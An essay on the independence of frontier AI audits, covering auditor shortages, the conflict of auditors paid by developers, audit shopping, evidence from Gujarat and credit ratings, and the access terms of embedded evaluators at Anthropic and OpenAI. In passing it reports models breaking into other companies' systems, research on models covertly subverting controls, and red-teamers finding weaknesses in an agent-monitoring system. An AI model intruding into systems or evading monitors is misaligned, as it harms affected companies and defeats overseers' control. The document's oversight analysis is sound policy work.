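The Frontier Model Forum reported in August 2025 that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Developers often want to hire the people who can do this work. If 15 developers each needed an AAL-2 audit every year, and an audit took ten specialists six months (both figures are guesses), the audits would take 75 person-years of specialist work annually. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the legal threshold could bring in hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updates it.

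Governments commonly phase in audit deadlines to give companies and auditors time to prepare. CMMC, the US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification programme, began with self-assessments in November 2025 and left most outside assessments at Level 2 until November 2026 or later. The department had estimated that about 76,600 organisations would eventually need an outside assessment at that level. Because each would need one every three years, even a hundred audit firms would have to complete about 255 each per year, or around 25,500 in total. Illinois has likewise given AI developers and auditors until 2028 to prepare.

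Delaying compulsory audits gives auditors time to recruit and train, and it avoids a rush of poor audits by whoever is available. But developers continue to assess themselves in the meantime. The first compulsory audits come nineteen months after the Illinois vote, which is enough time for about five major models at one release every 110 days. A delay alone won't create auditors, because firms will hire only if they believe the deadline will hold and clients will pay.

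The EU's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator has a similar weakness. It's fair to a small company that no evaluator has time for, but it could also help a large one that offers unattractive terms and then reports that no one applied. A certification scheme could allow the exception but give the developer the higher risk rating until an outsider has tested the model. That would give the developer a reason to help auditors grow.

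Because there are so few auditors, it matters what they assess first. The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is so specialised or secret that the developer lacks the expertise. For models far from any threshold, it thinks a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough. This is a sensible way to ration experts, and under it auditors would assess Alder's hacking tests long before Birch's.

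However, the Forum's members would mostly decide for themselves when to call in an auditor, and they would rely on their own tests to judge how far a model is from a threshold. If those tests underestimate how close the model is, auditors would not be called in for a model that needs them. A scheme owner should therefore reserve some auditor time for randomly chosen models that developers rate as low-risk.

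## Auditors paid by the firms they audit

The Illinois law forbids an auditor's fee from depending on the result of the audit. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again, so an auditor that writes a harsh report can lose next year's contract. Signatories of the White House Accord will also hire their own auditors. Most industries work this way, and evidence from several suggests that this arrangement makes auditors lenient.

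### The auditor's decision

When an auditor finds that a client has failed, it can report the failure and risk losing the client, or issue a pass and risk someone finding out. If it cares only about money, it gains by passing the client when

q × V > p × L

Here q is the chance that an unfavourable report loses the client, and V is the future profit the auditor expects from that client. The chance that someone exposes a false pass is p, and L is the auditor's loss from exposure, including fines, lost clients and perhaps its licence.

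Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $600,000 a year from Alder and expects to keep the work for another five years, so V is $3 million, ignoring interest. If failing Alder has an 80% chance of ending the relationship, it costs the auditor $2.4 million on average. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered and discovery would cost the auditor $20 million, knowingly giving one costs $1 million on average, $1.4 million less than failing Alder.

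The following table changes one thing at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Average cost of failing Alder | Average cost of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 million | $1 million |
| The auditor also makes $1 million a year from consulting for Alder | $6.4 million | $1 million |
| The auditor must leave after three yearly audits and is on its first | $0.96 million | $1 million |
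| A second team repeats one audit in five and detects 90% of false passes | $2.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Exposure costs $50 million | $2.4 million | $2.5 million |
| An outside body assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee | $0 | $1 million |

Rotation works here only by a narrow margin, and the calculation overstates its effect. If other developers avoid the auditor because it failed Alder, V also includes their business, and a three-year limit on one client does little to reduce V.

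An auditor can't lose more than it owns, so a $50 million fine does little to deter a firm worth $5 million. Actual fines can also be small. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* gives the example of the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who faced a fine of $745,000. In the Alder example, a fine of that size would not deter the auditor even if exposure were certain, unless it also drove clients away. Delay weakens a penalty further, because if exposure comes ten years later and the auditor discounts future money at 10% a year, the average cost of a false pass falls from $1 million to under $400,000.

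Real auditors probably rarely make this calculation. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite psychological work suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Someone who has spent months with Alder's staff may sincerely believe that a doubtful filter is good enough. Frontier AI has few agreed pass marks, which leaves a lot of room for doubt. If an auditor calls a filter "adequate", a critic will struggle to prove that this was a false pass rather than an honest judgement, which keeps p low.

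### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A client can get a lenient audit even when every auditor is honest. Suppose that five honest auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that Alder's weak controls are good enough. If someone assigns one of them at random, the chance of a false pass is 20%. If Alder can sound out all five and hire whichever is most favourable, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. (This assumes that the auditors make their mistakes independently. Auditors who use the same tests would agree more often.)

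Accounting researchers call this audit shopping. Rotation doesn't prevent it, and gives the client a new choice of auditor every few years. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping. A scheme owner could also require developers to disclose every auditor they approached, so that outsiders could see if several talks had ended without an agreement.

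Shopping for auditors makes them more lenient over time, because strict ones lose business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied this in New York State, where private businesses, mostly repair shops, test cars' emissions. A shop that passes a car may keep a customer whose repairs and servicing are worth thousands of dollars a year. Across 28 million tests at 11,423 sites, those with more competitors nearby had higher pass rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each extra competitor, up to about the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before. New businesses were the most lenient, and businesses with loyal customers responded less to competition.

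Bennett and colleagues found that competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Competitors weren't placed at random, so cars in areas with more of them might have been cleaner, but that wouldn't explain this pattern. A mechanic could temporarily adjust an older car before testing it, or test a different car in its place. Earlier studies that Bennett and colleagues cite, from California, Mexico and New York, estimated that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed got a fraudulent pass.

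Raising the standard may not help if testers can adjust the results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. A scheme owner that raises the pass mark for a biological filter should be suspicious if every developer passes the next month.

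### Credit ratings and Enron

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

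While only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the change. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save a typical borrower $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

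The higher ratings could also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with agencies paid by investors. The paper interprets Jiang and colleagues' result as a sign that ratings became more informative. One possible reason is that an agency learns more about a company that is its client. AI auditors also depend on developers for information, so a reform that cut both the financial tie and the auditor's access could make audits worse. The bond evidence from the 1970s therefore shows a modest increase in ratings, but not how much of it was due to bias.

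The mortgage ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a more serious case. Banks bundled mortgages together, sold shares in the bundles, and paid rating agencies to rate them. Scholl describes how a bank that couldn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency whose internal monitoring team judged these complex bundles more accurately than the team with business responsibilities, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the bad ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Poor forecasts of house prices also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from banks paying for their own ratings.

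Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron shows how consulting can worsen an auditor's conflict of interest. Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients abandoned it. Even the potential loss of the whole firm had not been a sufficient deterrent. The partners may have thought exposure unlikely. Those who handled Enron may also have had more to gain personally from keeping the client than they expected to lose if the firm suffered.

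American lawmakers responded by limiting the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit and creating a body to oversee auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also asked for compulsory rotation. Congress didn't adopt it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### An experiment that changed who chose and who paid

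The best evidence on a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered each plant with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. The rules already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

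It didn't work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost an estimated 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

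- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

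Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise repeat checks at some of the plants in the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the repeat checks found 59% over it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, in a band where they placed 73% of plants and the repeat checks found 19%.

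Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which left about 5% of readings falsely within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest people. Some misreporting continued. For chimney particles, auditors in the new system put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, while the repeat checks put 14% there.

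About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which rarely closed plants for small violations but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

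The study tested all the reforms as a package, so its randomized design can't separate their effects. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, after falling during the first year, which suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own. But the researchers argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without repeat checks, auditors could keep the higher fee, or share it with the plant, and still make up the readings. Even with repeat checks, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't assigned to plants.

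Part of this would transfer well to frontier AI. A second team can rerun an auditor's attacks on a filter or recheck fifty weight transfers, and compare the results. It can't as easily check a judgement that the release committee has real authority, because two competent auditors might honestly disagree. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

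### Ways to change who pays

There are five main designs, and none removes the conflict completely.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client payment, with rotation and a ban on consulting | The developer | The developer | It can pick a lenient auditor each time |
| Pooled levy | All developers, through a fund | The fund | Developers may control the fund or stop contributing |
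| Assignment by a third party | The developer or a fund, at a set fee | A regulator, the scheme owner or a lottery | The auditor may lack the right skills and has less reason to improve |
| Payment by insurers | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | The insurer doesn't bear losses above the policy limit |
| Donor funding | Charities and individuals | Usually the auditor and developer, by agreement | The developer can refuse, and donors can leave |

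Rotation with a consulting ban is the easiest option to introduce because developers could agree to it in a contract. It addresses the Andersen problem, but developers could still shop for a lenient auditor, and Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting. Frequent rotation is also expensive when an auditor needs months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for complex work. A single three-year term that the developer can neither shorten nor renew would give the auditor time to learn the systems without making its contract depend on pleasing the developer.

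Koivula and Tlaie give the most detailed plan for a levy. Companies would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million, apparently per company, at 2025 spending levels. That would probably cover even the most thorough audit at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Koivula and Tlaie also call for rotating assessors, setting rules on who qualifies, and giving assessors a protected channel to report interference.

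Under their plan, the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund and an independent non-profit would run it. Independent management is essential because the Forum's members are the developers that would be audited. If they controlled the fund, they could collectively favor lenient auditors instead of each shopping for one. A developer could also withdraw from a voluntary levy after a bad report, so payment should be compulsory. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment.

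A levy that pays auditors a flat fee but lets each developer pick its auditor would be a mistake. New York's vehicle emissions tests had something close to this design. Prices were restricted and car owners could choose their test site, which left the sites to compete on leniency. Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than where the money comes from. A proposal in California would have the state assign auditors to developers.

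Assigning auditors to developers is difficult in a small field. A lottery could send a cybersecurity firm to audit a biological filter. The assigner could avoid this by drawing at random from a shortlist of auditors with the right skills and no ties to the developer, although for some subjects the shortlist might have only two names. The fee also has to vary with the work, because a flat fee that suits Birch would lead an auditor at Alder to do less than the audit requires.

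Insurers are attractive payers because they lose money if an audit is wrong. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as the start of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. But boiler explosions were local, and an insurer could pay for one. Suppose an insurer covers Alder for up to $500 million, and the worst plausible accident would cost $50 billion. The insurer would bear only 1% of that loss, so it would have far too little reason to pay for audits that look for the risk of such an accident. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance will need strong liability laws to work. Brundage and colleagues like the idea of payment by insurers or regulators, but decline to recommend any payment model until there is more research.

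An insurer can also have a reason to be lenient. AIUC may sell more policies if certification is easy, but it also has a reason to keep its own standard strict, because it loses money if an agent it insures causes a claim.

### How AI evaluators are funded

Brundage and colleagues write that AI assessors generally rely on a mix of charitable funding and payments from frontier developers. The non-profit METR relies mainly on donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies and bars donations from employees of frontier developers. The donors it listed in November 2026 include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

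The ban on employees' donations is stricter than METR's earlier position. In a fundraising post, METR's founder, Barnes, said it was open to gifts from developers' staff if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Someone with a large shareholding in a developer could have been an important donor under that rule.

METR still gets free use of developers' models, which would otherwise cost it a lot. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this and its work on unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship". In the decision model, V can be access instead of money. An assessor that can't work without access has a reason to soften a harsh report that could end it, even if the developer pays the assessor nothing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want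 companies to let them back in.

Donor funding can also be concentrated. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress and runs benchmarks, received $22.7 million from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Such a large gift makes an organisation independent of developers, but it could lose its funding if the donor's priorities change. Donors may also have strong views about AI risk or own shares in a developer. According to its *Why donate?*, METR responds to these problems by seeking a wide range of independent donors. That seems the right policy for an evaluator, but donors seem unlikely to pay for yearly audits of every frontier developer.

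Commercial firms have the capacity to do these audits, but they often have other business with their clients. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't mention the potential conflict. Nobody has shown that the deal affected Accenture's work. But if it is worth more than the evaluation contract, it resembles Andersen's consulting for Enron, and a consulting ban that covers only advice to the client might not apply to it.

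Individual evaluators can have financial ties too. An evaluator who used to work at Alder may own shares that she can't sell for several years. If she has $5 million of them and expects an honest but unfavourable report to lower the company's value by 2%, she expects to lose $100,000 by writing it. There is some evidence from bond ratings on the effect of ownership. After Moody's listed on the stock exchange in 2000, two investors together held about 23.5% of it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated bonds from companies important to those two investors more favourably than S&P did, and that the difference was larger when the investors held bigger stakes for longer. The study concerned the agency's owners, not its analysts, but it suggests that an indirect financial interest can matter even when no client asks for a favour.

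An evaluator's job prospects are harder to regulate than her shareholdings. A young evaluator may hope to join the developer she is assessing, which can pay far more than a non-profit. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These are good rules, but a long waiting period would shrink an already small field, since they estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on frontier safety evaluation. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies.

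Friendships can also create conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that it shares an office centre with some developers' staff and that people on one assessment had close personal relationships with AI company employees. A reasonable rule might be to keep people with shares in a developer, pending job applications there or close relationships with its staff off that company's audits, and to have someone without such ties review the conclusions. Excluding everyone with a friend at a developer would be unreasonable.

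### Whether auditors should compete for clients

Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model that closely resembles Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's regulatory markets. Licensed verifiers compete for clients in both, but under Fathom's model companies opt in, in return for a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom takes donations from philanthropists but not from corporations.

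Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the summer's incidents made the need for independent verification urgent. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, but no outside institution could have discovered this or forced them to disclose it. Anthropic found its cases only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress that would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). They expect a market for verification to attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, building expertise outside the developers.

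Scholl thinks that if developers choose among verifiers, the verifiers will do the minimum that the government requires and compete on speed and price. He thinks licences won't stop this, because the rating agencies had government approval too, and an agency that refused to inflate its ratings would have lost market share long before any penalty for inflating them arrived. AI buyers may not demand strict checks either. The buyer of a building wants it to meet the fire code, but a business that buys an AI model may find light safeguards convenient, since other people bear much of the risk.

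The evidence supports Scholl on competition for clients. Competing testers in New York were more lenient, banks took their mortgage bundles to the agency that would give the rating they wanted, and Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements, even though the regulator could have struck them off. Freedman and Hadfield's comparison with company accounts also partly weakens their argument. They point out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, but those companies do choose and pay the auditor who decides.

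But the same evidence shows that private auditors can be made more reliable. In Gujarat, they reported truthfully much more often once someone other than the firms they audited assigned them, paid them and checked their work. This is consistent with both Freedman and Hadfield's view that expertise should build up in independent organisations and Scholl's view that developers shouldn't choose among them. Scholl also doubts that verification would be insulated from politics, but the evidence from Gujarat, New York and the bond market isn't relevant to that question.

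Scholl argues that random assignment would stop firms shopping for auditors, but would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. In the second year in Gujarat, auditors couldn't compete for plants but could earn more by being accurate, which suggests a way to keep some of that incentive. An AI scheme could give more assignments to auditors whose findings hold up in repeat checks, and extra pay to those who find serious faults that a second team confirms.

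This would reward accuracy on existing tests. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution with standard equipment and didn't need to invent a better method, whereas AI auditors constantly need new ones. A second team that reran the same outdated test would get the same wrong answer. The scheme owner would therefore have to pay for new methods separately, for instance by spending part of a levy on research. It could also require auditors to share successful tests with their rivals.

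## How much developers control what auditors see and publish

An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access, as METR does. The developer may also choose which question the auditor examines and which records and staff it sees, set the length of the visit, black out parts of the report, and decide whether to invite the auditor back.

Control over the records alone can make a good result nearly worthless. Suppose an auditor checks Alder's rule that two people approve every transfer of weights. Alder made 2,000 transfers last year but withholds the records of 200, which it says belong to a secret project. The auditor samples 59 of the other 1,800 and finds no failures, which supports a failure rate below 5% among the transfers it could see. But all 200 hidden transfers could have broken the rule. If w is the share of cases that the developer withholds, and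 b is the upper bound for the rest, then

upper bound for all cases = (1 − w) × b + w

With w at 10% and b at 4.95%, the bound is 14.5%. Even if the auditor checked all 1,800 visible transfers and found no faults, the bound would still be 10%. These figures assume the worst case, which an auditor can't dismiss when the developer decides which records to withhold.

Which questions auditors investigate matters as much. Developers used to invite outsiders to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, wants more of this work, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

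Both Anthropic and OpenAI have started several evaluators on small assignments without committing to a next stage. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Starting small with a new partner is sensible, but it also means the developer reads the first report before deciding how much the evaluator will see next time.

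### Five minimum conditions

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on the terms such evaluators need, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). In plain words, the conditions are:

1. No developer owns or governs the evaluator, and the evaluator has no other significant business with the developer. Its pay doesn't depend on its findings, it discloses conflicts of interest, and it has the final say over its own text.
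2. Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise. They can tell the public where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, along with the terms they worked under, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
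4. The company can't punish an evaluator for an unflattering result by suing it, and the evaluator's funding continues whatever it finds.
5. Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can also talk to staff candidly and one to one.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also people who run evaluation organisations and would benefit from better terms. The conditions don't suit everyone in the industry, though. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products, so it would probably fail the first one.

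### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The two companies then negotiated different terms. The main documents are Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds detail on Apollo's access, and its *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds detail on METR's access. Both articles relay reporting by TechCrunch.

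Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes its usual policy on fees. In the table, "not found" means that searches up to early December found no public statement of the term.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Contact with employees | Duration | Payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Company laptops, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team like colleagues | Not found | Terms not found; METR lives on donations | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
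| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert OpenAI's controls, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Code, data, training results and intermediate model versions, for agreed claims, models and periods | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Four months | Fee not found; Apollo usually asks for a market rate that doesn't depend on the result | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
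| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitoring | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not found | Not found | Terms not found; METR lives on donations | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information; details not found |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | Six weeks | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
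| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems; details not found | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; contact terms not found | Not found | Not found | Publishes findings as the work proceeds; redaction terms not found |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the Forum's conditions. Six METR employees work there, and METR can publish findings about risks and incidents that Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet. But METR can't see the model architecture, a restriction that goes further than the Forum's letter allows. The architecture belongs to Anthropic, not a third party, so METR should be able to see it if Anthropic's own risk assessors can.

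Reuters describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the first tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and far more access.

According to UA.News, Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its inspectors. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's right to publish without a veto partly answers the essay's wider claim that METR can't be a meaningful check. But Anthropic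 can still revoke METR's authority, and although METR can embarrass the company, it can't compel Anthropic to do anything, including keep METR on.

OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter restrictions. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Each Transluce employee who takes part also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair reasons to screen people, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

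The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem. Transluce will examine at least one such model but won't be able to tell the public what it finds.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like", and several outsiders have concluded that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is one of them, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI invited them without being legally required to. He also notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and doesn't mention what Altman said on 12 September.

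The sharpest complaints concern contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This rule would probably deter employees who want to raise a concern in confidence.

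Suppose Alder has 1,000 technical staff, and 20 of them know that managers ignored a warning from a monitoring system. An auditor who interviews 30 people at random has about a 46% chance of meeting at least one of the 20. If Alder picks the 30 for its approved list, the chance could be zero even if nobody lies. An auditor who could search internal messages might find the warning without interviewing anyone.

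According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against a report based on rumor, but the claims it makes hardest to publish are those that leave no paper trail, such as an account of a manager telling staff not to write something down.

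OpenAI rejects the suggestion that the access it gives evaluators is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Nobody has settled standards for this kind of work, but the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months before OpenAI announced its programme, so OpenAI could have adopted them or explained where it disagreed.

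Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

### The October dismissals

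In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical point of contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio, the three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced its programme, Korbak called Altman's September statement "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

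OpenAI has responded publicly that the programme is in its first stage and that access will grow. The broadcaster's report includes no explanation from the company for the dismissals, and it doesn't establish any link between Korbak's dismissal and his dealings with the evaluators. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who happens to work with auditors, and confidentiality often stops it from disclosing them.

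Even so, the case shows a gap in the Forum's conditions, which protect evaluators from retaliation but do not explicitly protect the employees who help them. An auditor with full access to staff will learn little if those staff think they could lose their jobs for being candid. A certification scheme could require developers to tell the auditor promptly when they dismiss or move someone who has been a point of contact, and to let the auditor interview that person privately.

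### Six days inside OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the July attack on Hugging Face at short notice. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three attended every day, they had 18 person-days, whereas Apollo's team of six will have roughly 500 over its four months. Searches found no statement of whether OpenAI paid for the investigation.

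The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' summaries often left out key details, got things wrong, sounded too confident or were very hard to understand. He also said that researchers lack good methods for understanding what a large group of cooperating agents is doing.

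These limits are serious, and the investigators were right to disclose them. An agent that misses one message in ten will do so even if the auditor is honest. The auditor could estimate the error rate by having people reread a random sample of what the agents read, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the pollution readings. But rereading takes time, and the investigators had only six days on site.

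Longer visits have produced more specific results. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee did the same at Anthropic for three weeks earlier in the year, also successfully. Those projects had a narrower question and the testers could choose what to attack, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had to reconstruct an event from records someone else had kept.

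### Why developers withhold information

Developers give three main reasons for restricting evaluators, and each is partly right. The first is that some information would help malicious actors, which is why Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work.

The second reason is personal and customer data. A developer's logs contain conversations that users believed were private, and the Forum accepts in its conditions that evaluators shouldn't see all of them. This is a problem when an auditor needs records of real use to find out whether a model behaves differently outside tests. Removing names helps protect users, but people often reveal who they are in what they write.

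Trade secrets cause the most trouble. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that companies may regard information relevant to a model's risks as crucial intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

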